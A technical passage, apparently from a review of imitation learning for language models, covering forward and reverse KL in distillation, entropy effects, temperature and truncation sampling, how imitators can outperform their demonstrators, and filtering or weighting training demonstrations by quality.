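The second imitator's reverse KL is only 0.05 nats, yet forward KL pushes D back up about twelve times as hard as reverse KL does. This is because the reverse slope contains the factor $q_j$, which shrinks the correction for any reply the imitator has nearly stopped giving. The correction shrinks even when training computes the divergence over all replies instead of relying on samples from the imitator.

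Flexible models eventually learn the same distribution with either direction of KL, but they learn its parts in a different order, which matters because developers stop training early. Wu and colleagues note that a typical distillation run makes 10 or 20 passes through its data, while their toy students needed more than 50 to converge. They found that in the early passes, forward KL fits the teacher's likely tokens first and reverse KL fits the unlikely ones first. Fitting the unlikely tokens mostly means removing probability that the student had wrongly given them, so this result is consistent with reverse KL being mode seeking.

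### Large vocabularies and small students

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply that more training would not remove the difference. The proof of a shared optimum assumes a student with enough capacity to match its teacher, but distillation usually aims for a smaller student. They add that vocabulary size matters. In a toy example with 1,000 possible tokens, both directions reached similar solutions after 300 passes. With 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, reverse KL had progressed much further after the same number of passes, because it gives little weight to the thousands of tokens to which the student already assigns low probability.

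The same property makes the student overconfident. Luong and colleagues split reverse KL into a part for one chosen token and a part for all the others:

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \text{KL}(\tilde q\,\|\,\tilde p) + (1 - q_m)\,\text{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p).$$

Here $m$ is the chosen token, $\tilde q$ and $\tilde p$ contain only its probability and the combined probability of all other tokens, and $\hat q$ and $\hat p$ describe how that combined probability is divided among them. Because of the factor $1 - q_m$, a student that can't divide it correctly can reduce the penalty by giving more probability to $m$.

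Suppose a student has to give B, C and D equal probabilities and can adjust only A's share. Forward KL splits in a similar way, but it weights the second part by the staff's 50% for the other replies, a weight the student can't change. The best student therefore gives A its correct 50% and the other three 16.7% each. Under reverse KL, the best student's mistakes about B, C and D lead it to raise A to 56% and give the others 14.7% each.

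The effect also appeared in trained language models. Students trained with reverse KL had an average prediction confidence of 0.91, against 0.75 for forward KL, and were more confident than their teacher. The reverse KL students also scored lower on Distinct-2, a measure of how many different two-word sequences a model uses, with 0.600 against 0.755 for forward KL. A second measure of variety, which compares whole outputs for overlap, hardly differed between the two, so the loss of variety depends partly on how one measures it.

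Wu and colleagues are right that reverse KL has no built-in preference for a single mode when the student can express several. But their proof covers a student that can set every probability separately in every context. Real student models reuse the same parameters across millions of contexts, so improving the fit in one context can worsen it in another, and the direction of the divergence affects the resulting trade-offs.

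### An identity for forward KL

Zucchet and Linderman found an exact rule for what those compromises do to entropy under forward KL. At the end of training,

$$\text{student's entropy} = \text{teacher's entropy} + \text{remaining forward KL},$$

averaged over the training contexts. The limited student of the phone shop obeys it. The staff's entropy is 1.65 bits, the student's remaining forward KL is 0.14 bits, and its entropy is 1.79 bits.

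The proof uses a small change of temperature. Multiplying all of a student's logits by 1.01 makes its distributions slightly sharper, and multiplying by 0.99 makes them slightly flatter. At the end of training, neither change lowers the loss. The slope of the loss under this scaling is the average logit of the tokens the student would produce minus the average logit of the tokens the teacher would produce, so the two averages must be equal. Within a context, a token's log probability is its logit minus a constant, so the average of $\log \frac{1}{q}$ is also the same over the student's outputs as over the teacher's. The average over the student's outputs is the student's entropy, and the average over the teacher's outputs is the log loss, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

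The identity holds when the student has a softmax output whose logits training can rescale, as ordinary language models do, and has reached a point where further training no longer changes the loss. The student doesn't have to be close to the teacher. The identity holds for the average over contexts, so the student can still have less entropy than the teacher in some of them.

In ordinary training on human text, the writers are the teacher. Nobody knows the true entropy of human text, but the identity can still be tested because it also implies that a fully trained model's entropy equals its log loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and on eight smaller Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. The two quantities agreed closely, even though developers usually stop such training runs before they fully converge. Larger models had lower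 losses and correspondingly lower entropy.

A base model that fits human text imperfectly therefore tends to spread its probability too widely, giving some to text that people wouldn't write. This fits the earlier finding by Jacobs and Grobol that small models give too little probability to the word most people choose. Poor imitation alone also can't explain why assistants are so repetitive, since under forward KL a worse fit makes a model broader on average.

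Supervised fine-tuning reduced the entropy of the OLMo 2 models, although it also uses forward KL. This is consistent with the identity, which applies to the model and its current training data, because fine-tuning data have low entropy. After fine-tuning, the models' entropy still matched their loss on the new data but no longer matched their loss on the original pre-training text.

### When reverse KL lowers entropy

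Reverse KL has no such rule. It usually makes a student less varied than its teacher, but not always. In the phone shop, the limited student's entropy under reverse KL is 1.69 bits, slightly more than the staff's 1.65. Although the student gives A too much probability, its entropy is higher because it spreads the rest too evenly.

Two opposing forces are at work, which become visible when reverse KL is written as

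$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{1}{p_j} - H(q).$$

The first term pushes the student toward tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. Subtracting the entropy $H(q)$ rewards the student for spreading its probability over more tokens. The first term dominates if the teacher puts most of its probability on a few tokens. If the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, the first term is nearly the same for all of them, so the entropy term dominates.

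To test when the direction matters, Zucchet and Linderman built a toy language model with 64 tokens. The student is a single layer of weights that has to produce the right distribution for every context, so adding contexts makes the task harder without changing the student. With few contexts, the student matched the teacher and the direction made almost no difference. With more contexts, forward KL pushed the student's entropy above the teacher's and reverse KL pushed it below. With very many contexts, or a teacher with very high entropy, reverse KL also raised the student's entropy. As the teacher's distribution approaches uniform, the two directions become the same objective.

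That last regime may be rare in practice. In the paper's experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's, although the theory suggests it could still do so in individual contexts where no single option dominates the teacher's distribution.

### The divergence or the student's own outputs

Reverse KL is often used with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the responses and the teacher scores each token. They are paired because reverse KL over whole responses is an average over the student's own outputs. If the student's responses become less varied under this method, the cause could be the divergence or training only on its own outputs.

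Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured such a loss in a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. On competition math problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens came at points of high entropy, where several continuations were plausible, compared with 6.8% of the student's. These points matter in mathematics because lines of reasoning often branch there. Jin and colleagues attribute the loss to reverse KL, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of on-policy training.

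Zucchet and Linderman separated the direction of the divergence from the source of the text by applying the divergence to one token at a time, which allows either direction to be used with text from any source. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on math problems with forward or reverse KL, using either its own responses or the teacher's. They repeated this with three teachers of different sizes, for a total of twelve runs with one seed each. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own responses raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times larger. The low entropy of on-policy distillation is therefore mainly due to reverse KL on individual tokens.

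A small difference in entropy can grow if the student later becomes the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a successful solution to the problem. That information makes the teacher more certain, so the student loses some entropy by copying it, and the next teacher starts with less. Zucchet and Linderman tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant on chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed with reverse KL. With a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL, entropy remained stable when the teacher changed slowly but collapsed when the teacher changed as fast as the student. The direction is therefore one of several settings that affect whether variety remains after repeated copying.

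### Does either direction give better answers?

The evidence on quality is less consistent than the evidence on entropy. Wu and colleagues compared the two directions for two teacher-student pairs on three sets of instructions, using ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer from 0 to 100. Reverse KL scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by at most 1.7 points, and forward KL scored 0.8 points higher in the sixth. For the larger pair, averaging the two losses scored higher than either loss alone on every set, and beat reverse KL by more than 2 points on two of them. This would make sense if each loss corrects errors early in training that the other corrects only later.

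Even this small advantage for reverse KL may depend on the temperature used in distillation. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities before they are compared. At a temperature of 2, for example, the staff's shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5% would become about 38, 29, 21 and 12%, which gives the rarer replies more weight in training. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, report that reverse KL did better at temperature 1 on tests of following instructions, while forward KL did consistently better at higher temperatures. They explain that softening brings the less likely tokens into forward KL's corrections but mostly just rescales reverse KL's corrections. Many of the comparisons that favored reverse KL had left out temperature.

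The best choice can also vary from one token to the next. Jin and colleagues used reverse KL throughout and added forward KL only where the teacher's entropy was high. They tested each student on six sets of math problems, with eight attempts per problem. For a 4-billion-parameter student, average accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 5.1 points higher. A 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on the same measures. The larger student improved more in the share of problems solved at least once than in average accuracy, as one would expect if the forward term preserved alternative lines of reasoning.

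A student with more entropy can also look worse than it is. Zucchet and Linderman first tested their twelve math students by sampling at temperature 1. Students trained with reverse KL were slightly more accurate than the untrained student, and those trained with forward KL were less accurate. One unlikely token can ruin a long solution, and students trained with forward KL produce more unlikely tokens. At temperature 0.6, with the least likely tokens excluded and more room for long answers, all twelve students scored between 43.0 and 46.3%, above the untrained student's 42.9%. Much of forward KL's apparent disadvantage may therefore have come from how answers were generated in the first test.

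## What does low-temperature sampling do to an imitator?

The builder of an imitator can narrow its behavior even after training, by lowering the temperature at which software draws its outputs. If $p_i$ is the trained model's probability for reply $i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

In practice, the software divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax, which gives the same result. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales. As $T$ approaches 0, the most likely option takes all the probability. Greedy decoding applies this limit token by token.

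Suppose an imitator has copied the phone shop's staff perfectly, and treat each kind of reply as a single option.

| Temperature | A, adequate | B, false | C, excellent | D, abusive | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 92.6% | 7.2% | 0.2% | under 0.001% | 0.40 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator insults one customer in 146 instead of one in 20, and gives the excellent reply to one in 16 instead of one in seven. Temperature affects a reply only according to how common it is, so lowering the temperature can't remove the insults without removing most of the excellent replies. The rice myth survives better than either because it is more common.

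### Reverse KL with a penalty on entropy

Low temperature has an exact relationship to reverse KL. Consider an imitator that minimizes

$$\sum_i q_i \log\frac{1}{p_i} - T\,H(q).$$

The first term is small when the imitator gives replies that are common among people. The second rewards it for spreading its probability, and $T$ sets the size of that reward. Writing out the entropy and collecting terms gives

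$$T\sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i^{1/T}} = T\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_T) - T\log Z,$$

where $Z = \sum_j p_j^{1/T}$ and $p_T$ is the human policy at temperature $T$, that is, $p_i^{1/T}/Z$. The imitator can't change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $q = p_T$. The best policy is therefore the human policy sampled at temperature $T$.

At $T = 1$, the objective is ordinary reverse KL. At other temperatures it equals

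$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + (1-T)\,H(q),$$

so lowering the temperature amounts to adding a penalty on entropy. With $T = 0.5$, an exact copy of the staff scores 0.82 bits, always answering A scores 1.00, and the middle row of the table scores 0.73, the lowest possible.

This is a stronger kind of mode seeking than reverse KL alone. A perfectly flexible imitator matches the staff's shares under reverse KL, but adding the entropy penalty makes it narrower than the staff because the target itself is narrower.

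Reinforcement learning can also target a low-temperature version of a model's distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) consider a model that is rewarded for writing text that was likely under the original model and penalized, using reverse KL, for departing from that model. If the reward is $\beta(\alpha - 1)\log p$, where $p$ is the original model's distribution and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is proportional to $p^\alpha$, which is the original distribution at temperature $1/\alpha$.

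### Nucleus sampling

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but doesn't remove them, so together they can still spoil a long text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed removing them with nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling. At each step, this method keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. The set is small when a few tokens have most of the probability and large when the probability is spread over many.

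In the phone shop example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps A, B and C, which together have 95% of the probability. This gives the earlier imitator that never produces D, which has a low reverse KL and an infinite forward KL. A threshold of 0.75 keeps only A and B, so the excellent reply disappears and the myth rises to 37.5%.

Truncation works partly because it removes the probability that a cloned model gives to text people would never write. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution. Truncation can also remove rare continuations that people do write.

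The order matters when combining temperature with truncation, and most software applies temperature first. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. In long generations by ten of the models, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. Coding agents with the same threshold resolved none of 100 software issues at temperature 2 because their commands turned into garbled text. Truncating first keeps the set of candidate tokens the same at every temperature.

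### One token at a time or a whole reply at once

The table above shows the effect of sharpening whole replies, but real software applies temperature to each token in turn, which gives different results. In the shop, 65% of replies open with "Switch it off", 30% with "Bury" and 5% with "You". If we square and rescale these shares, then do the same for the choice between the A and C endings, we get the following:

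| At temperature 0.5 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole replies | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Token by token | 75.3% | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.5% |

The rice reply does worse token by token because it has to compete with A and C combined at the first word. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, state the difference in general. When $\alpha = 1/T$, the weight of a next token is

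$$\text{whole sequence: } \sum_{\text{endings}} p^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{token by token: } \Big(\sum_{\text{endings}} p\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

Low-temperature token-by-token sampling therefore gives more weight than whole-sequence sharpening to openings that many moderately likely texts share, and less to openings that lead to one very likely text. In a small example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), 40% of answers begin with a token that is followed by one of two equally likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 reduces that share to 31%, compared with 21% for whole-sequence sharpening with $\alpha = 2$.

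Sampling exactly from the sharpened whole-sequence distribution would require summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and tending to keep the likelier version, which generates nearly nine times the usual number of tokens. On competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with a low temperature applied to each token and 74.8% with their method, so most of the gain came from low temperature alone. Talwar and colleagues question whether the rest comes from matching the sharpened distribution. They found that such samplers don't reach that distribution with realistic amounts of computing and behave more like a search for high-probability text. When they fine-tuned models to match the distribution much more closely, the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks.

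### Why an exact copy can't beat its best teacher

Low-temperature sampling makes an imitator choose common behavior more often. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can improve accuracy because it acts as a majority vote among the people in the data. The paper uses "transcendence" to mean that an imitator outperforms every person it learned from.

They first prove that exact imitation can't achieve this in their setting. Suppose $k$ experts wrote the data and each was equally likely to have answered any given question. A model that minimizes the log loss perfectly, with unlimited data, learns the average of the experts' policies. Its expected reward $R$ is then the average of their rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

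$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i).$$

Lowering the temperature breaks this limit because it changes the moves' shares instead of averaging them. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time. The rest of the time, each plays one bad move, and it is a different move for each player. In their combined games, the best move has a 40% share and each bad move has 20%. An imitator that copies these shares perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time, as often as each player. At temperature 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and near temperature 0 it almost always does.

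The general result is that some range of low temperatures beats the best expert if and only if always giving the most common answer does. Zhang and colleagues identify two cases in which that holds. One is a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. The other is a group of experts who are each reliable on their own part of the problem and guess at random elsewhere, provided that the test covers more than one part. (The paper's formula applies the softmax to probabilities instead of logits. This gives different shares at ordinary temperatures, but both versions have the same limit at zero, on which the proof relies.)

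### Chess players rated 1000, a model rated 1500

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess site Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The training data contained the games as text, without ratings, board positions or rules. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

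At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the model with the 1000 cap, Zhang and colleagues compared the moves it made at temperature 0.001 with those it would have sampled at temperature 1. Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning was 2.15 percentage points higher on average with the low-temperature moves, and in some positions more than 5 points higher. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This is consistent with the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different places.

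The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The paper's proposed explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does. Stronger players' remaining errors come from things most of them don't understand, so a vote can't correct them. In support, the paper shows that the entropy of players' moves in common positions fell as the rating cap rose.

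That evidence is suggestive but limited. It covers only three datasets, and mostly openings and endgames, because few middlegame positions recur often enough to measure. Entropy also measures how varied the moves were, not whether the mistakes were scattered. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may be unable to get much above 1500, whichever players it learns from. An experiment that varied the diversity of the games while holding the players' strength fixed could distinguish between the two explanations.

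Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved the accuracy of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. They stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Scattered errors, shared errors and specialists

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of independent errors directly. They invented a world of fictional entities, simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on those paragraphs. Each expert had correct beliefs about a fixed share of the facts and independently random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single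 expert.

The right answer needed only 20% of the vote because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives. The same arithmetic hurts the imitator when the most common answer is a widely shared falsehood. If rice were the most common reply in the shop at 50% and A had 30%, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the rice myth to 68.5%. The most common reply may also be sound but not the best, as in the shop, where a low temperature favors A over the better reply, C.

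Abreu and colleagues describe another way for an imitator to beat the best expert, one that doesn't depend on voting. The proof that exact imitation can't do this assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question, but people tend to write about what they know. Suppose one employee specializes in water damage and another in batteries, and half the questions are about each. Each employee is right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other. Each answers 80% of the questions in their own field, and the other employee answers the rest. An exact copy of their combined replies is right 82% of the time, whereas either employee answering everything would be right 70% of the time. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues show that an exact copy can beat both only if each tends to answer more often where they are better than the other.

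In the paper's simulations, when experts specialized in this way, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even though each knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own fields. A language model may therefore already get much of the benefit of its many authors at temperature 1.

### The likeliest text can be an empty one

A vote makes sense when many people give the same answer, such as the same chess move. In open-ended writing, almost every text is unique, and the most likely one can be very poor.

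*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an early case in machine translation. Translation systems normally use beam search, which keeps a few of the most likely partial translations at each step and can miss the most likely complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search guaranteed to find it. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most likely German translation was an empty string. The average quality score fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with the exact search, so the system's quality had depended on beam search missing the most likely translation. Each additional word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, which puts long translations at a disadvantage.

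Better training does not necessarily remove the problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) point out in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model's most likely output can be terrible if good answers come in many versions and a bad one comes in few. Suppose the shop's staff phrase A, B and C in a hundred equally common ways each but always write the insult in the same words. Each version of A then has a probability of 0.5%, while the insult has 5%, making it the most likely reply by a factor of ten. Sharpening whole replies at a temperature of 0.5 would raise the insult's probability from 5% to 41%. Token-by-token sampling would still avoid it, because only 5% of replies begin with "You".

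The effect grows quickly with the number of good answers. Yoshida and colleagues consider a paper whose abstract could be written in $2^{100}$ equally good ways. If ten bad texts together make up even $10^{-29}$ of the training data, one of them is the most likely output. They also tested 1,000 instructions and found that the most likely response was empty for 70.7% of them with LLaMA-7B, a base model, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The instructions for which LLaMA's most likely response was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer. When the researchers searched a translation model and a story model for the most likely text of a given length, the results were nearly always fluent if that length was long enough.

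*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, which is why exact search of this kind is rare. Greedy decoding takes little compute but fails in its own way, which Holtzman and colleagues measured by having GPT-2 continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. Perplexity in the table is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing from at each step.

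| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% |
| Temperature 1 | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Human text is much less predictable than greedy text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so text made up only of expected words is unnatural. Aboulalaâ adds a purely statistical reason. If the most likely word has a probability of 45% at every step, a writer who follows these probabilities will choose it 100 times in a row about twice in $10^{35}$ attempts. Typical texts therefore mix likely and unlikely words, which makes the most likely text atypical.

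### Whether newer models still loop

Repetition became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, but it returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on outputs from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more often than the original, so the researchers attribute the difference to errors in learning.

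One of their mechanisms combines mode covering in training with mode seeking in sampling. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates something earlier 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from four others, the log loss makes it divide the 70% equally among all five, giving each 14%. Restating is then the most likely action, at 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. A higher temperature lets the student escape this repetition, but the student still gives the correct step too little probability, so its solutions remain longer than necessary.

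Developers have therefore usually recommended temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that most of the 2025-generation commercial models it tested still had loop rates above 15% on numerical tasks designed to provoke loops. Some numerical loops persisted at temperature 1.

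In ordinary long-form writing, the old failure has mostly disappeared. Roush and colleagues tested some truncation rules so strict that, at temperature 1, the median number of candidates per step was one, which is close to greedy decoding. Between 90 and 93% of long pieces written at that temperature stayed coherent throughout and did not end in a loop, with little difference between strict and looser rules. When they forced models to continue to 16,000 tokens, quality at temperature 1 fell from about 5 out of 10 to 2.5 under every truncation rule.

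## What changes when demonstrations are selected by quality?

Lowering the temperature favors common replies, but a developer who wants to favor good ones needs some way to judge quality. Selecting demonstrations by quality changes the distribution that the imitator copies, so the training loss can stay the same.

Suppose the developer multiplies the log loss on each demonstration of reply $i$ by a weight $w_i$. The average loss becomes

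$$\sum_i p_i w_i \log\frac{1}{q_i} = Z\sum_i \tilde p_i \log\frac{1}{q_i}, \qquad \tilde p_i = \frac{p_i w_i}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j w_j.$$

The imitator can't change $Z$, so its best policy is $q = \tilde p$. The objective is still ordinary forward KL, with $\tilde p$ as the new target. Filtering is the case where every weight is 1 or 0.

In the phone shop, deleting the false reply B and the abusive reply D leaves 65 of every 100 demonstrations. An imitator trained on those gives A 76.9% of the time (50/65) and C 23.1% (15/65). It gives fewer kinds of reply than the staff do, but it covers both replies that remain, in the staff's ratio of 10 to 3.

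Lowering the temperature also reweights the replies, since $p_i^{1/T} = p_i \cdot p_i^{1/T-1}$. At a temperature of 0.5, each reply is weighted by its own share, so the common rice myth remains and the excellent reply becomes rarer, whereas the filter removes the myth and makes the excellent reply more common.

### Cloning only the best runs

In robotics and games, the task itself often provides a score for judging demonstrations. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested a filter called percentile behavioral cloning, which sorts recorded runs by total reward and clones only the top X% of the data. The demonstrators were programs at various stages of training. In the table, 100 is an expert program's score for the robots and a professional player's score for the Atari games.

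| Data cloned | Simulated robots, average of 8 datasets | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 56.7 | 28.5 | 2.5 |
| Top 25% | 52.7 | 73.5 | 13.3 |
| Top 40% | 49.4 | 108.2 | 72.7 |
| All | 39.5 | 138.9 | 85.2 |

For the robots, almost all of the gain came from four datasets recorded from a program while it was still learning, which therefore mixed clumsy runs with competent ones. Keeping the top 10% of runs raised the average on these datasets from about 19 to about 54. The filter made almost no difference on the other four, each recorded from a single mediocre program. Runs by one program probably differ mostly by luck, so the best runs show little more skill than the rest.

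Discarding data can leave too little to learn from. In the Atari experiments, Chen and colleagues started with only 1% of a larger collection, and a tenth of that was not enough. They also note that finding the best percentage to keep requires testing the policy trained on each subset, which isn't always possible.

An imitator trained only on good demonstrations can greatly outperform its demonstrators. In one of the paper's tests, a player must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. The demonstrators moved at random and succeeded about 3% of the time. Cloning all 10,000 of their runs gave a success rate of 1.6%, while cloning only the successful runs gave 95.1%. The proof that an exact copy can't beat its best teacher doesn't apply here, because the imitator is no longer copying the demonstrators' average behavior.

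Later work strengthens the case for simple filtering. A Decision Transformer learns from all runs, each labeled with its reward, and is then given a high reward as its target. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared it with filtered cloning on nine robot datasets where the reward arrived only at the end of a run. The average scores were 38.7 for cloning every run, 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 78.2 for cloning the top 10% of runs. The last two scores are within each other's margin of error, but the filtered clone used a network half the size and trained about three times faster. On two robot arm tasks where fewer than one in five recorded runs had succeeded, cloning only the successes raised the success rate from 46% to 94% and from 45% to 84%.

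Some of these gains may come from having fewer modes to fit. A small network that predicts a single movement averages between good and bad runs, so deleting the bad runs removes this averaging as well as the bad behavior.

### Soft weights and the best of n

A filter gives the same weight to every demonstration it keeps, whether barely acceptable or superb. Reward-weighted cloning gives each demonstration a weight $w = e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ makes the selection stricter. Advantage-weighted cloning replaces $R$ with the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward expected in that situation. This subtraction stops easy questions, on which every reply scores well, from dominating the training. It doesn't change the relative weights of demonstrations within a situation, because it multiplies them all by the same constant.

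Best-of-n fine-tuning selects among the imitator's own outputs. The model writes $n$ replies to each prompt, the judge picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the picks with the usual log loss. If $F_i$ is the share of replies that the judge ranks no higher than reply $i$, the new target is

$$\tilde p_i = F_i^{\,n} - (F_i - p_i)^n.$$

The table assumes a judge who ranks the shop's replies C, A, B, D, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −2.

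| Selection | A, adequate | B, false | C, excellent | D, abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Delete B and D | 76.9% | 0 | 23.1% | 0 |
| Reward weights, $\beta = 1$ | 49.0% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 0.2% |
| Reward weights, $\beta = 0.5$ | 30.3% | 2.5% | 67.2% | under 0.01% |
| Best of 4 | 50.7% | 1.5% | 47.8% | under 0.001% |
| Best of 16 | 7.4% | under 0.001% | 92.6% | under 0.001% |

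Two rounds of best-of-4 have the same target as one round of best-of-16, so repeating the procedure quickly removes variety, including the good kind. Each round has a limit, though. Best-of-n can't make any reply more than $n$ times as common as before, and a filter that keeps a fraction $f$ of the data can't make any reply more than $1/f$ times as common. (Quantilizers, a proposal for limiting harmful acts, rely on the second bound.)

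In practice, soft weights have done worse than the arithmetic suggests. Chen and colleagues report an average score of about 48 on nine robot datasets for their own unfiltered clone, compared with about 34 for previously published results from advantage-weighted cloning. The advantage-weighted scores come from a different implementation, but language models show a similar pattern. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that both kinds of weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. A likely reason is that a large $\beta$ leaves bad examples with considerable weight, while a small one lets a few top examples dominate the loss.

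### Dropping whatever surprises the model

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, selected demonstrations without an outside judge. They were training a model to write headlines for news articles and checked 300 human headlines by hand. About 35% contained facts that weren't in the article, such as the day of the week. A model that faithfully imitates such headlines learns to invent facts. An ordinary language model also assigned these headlines lower probability, with an average log loss of 34.3 against 20.5 for the rest.

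Loss truncation uses that difference. The model first trains normally on all the examples, because early losses are not very informative and the model can learn grammar even from bad headlines. The software then keeps a running estimate of the losses and skips every example whose loss is in the top fraction $c$, which Kang and Hashimoto set to 0.6. They evaluated the results with HUSE, which combines human ratings with model probabilities to estimate how hard it is to tell a model's text from human text. A score of 1 means the two are indistinguishable.

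| Method | HUSE | Quality part | Diversity part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, plain sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Log loss, nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Loss truncation, plain sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Loss truncation, likeliest tenth of samples | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Truncating the training data thus gave slightly better quality than nucleus sampling and lost much less variety. The last row adds a form of best-of-n selection that ranks samples by the model's own probability. People rated the selected headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.63 for human headlines, but the selected headlines had little variety.

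The paper also proves a guarantee. If $p_t$ is the human distribution with any fraction $c$ removed, then

$$\text{TV}(p,q)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q) + 2c + c^2,$$

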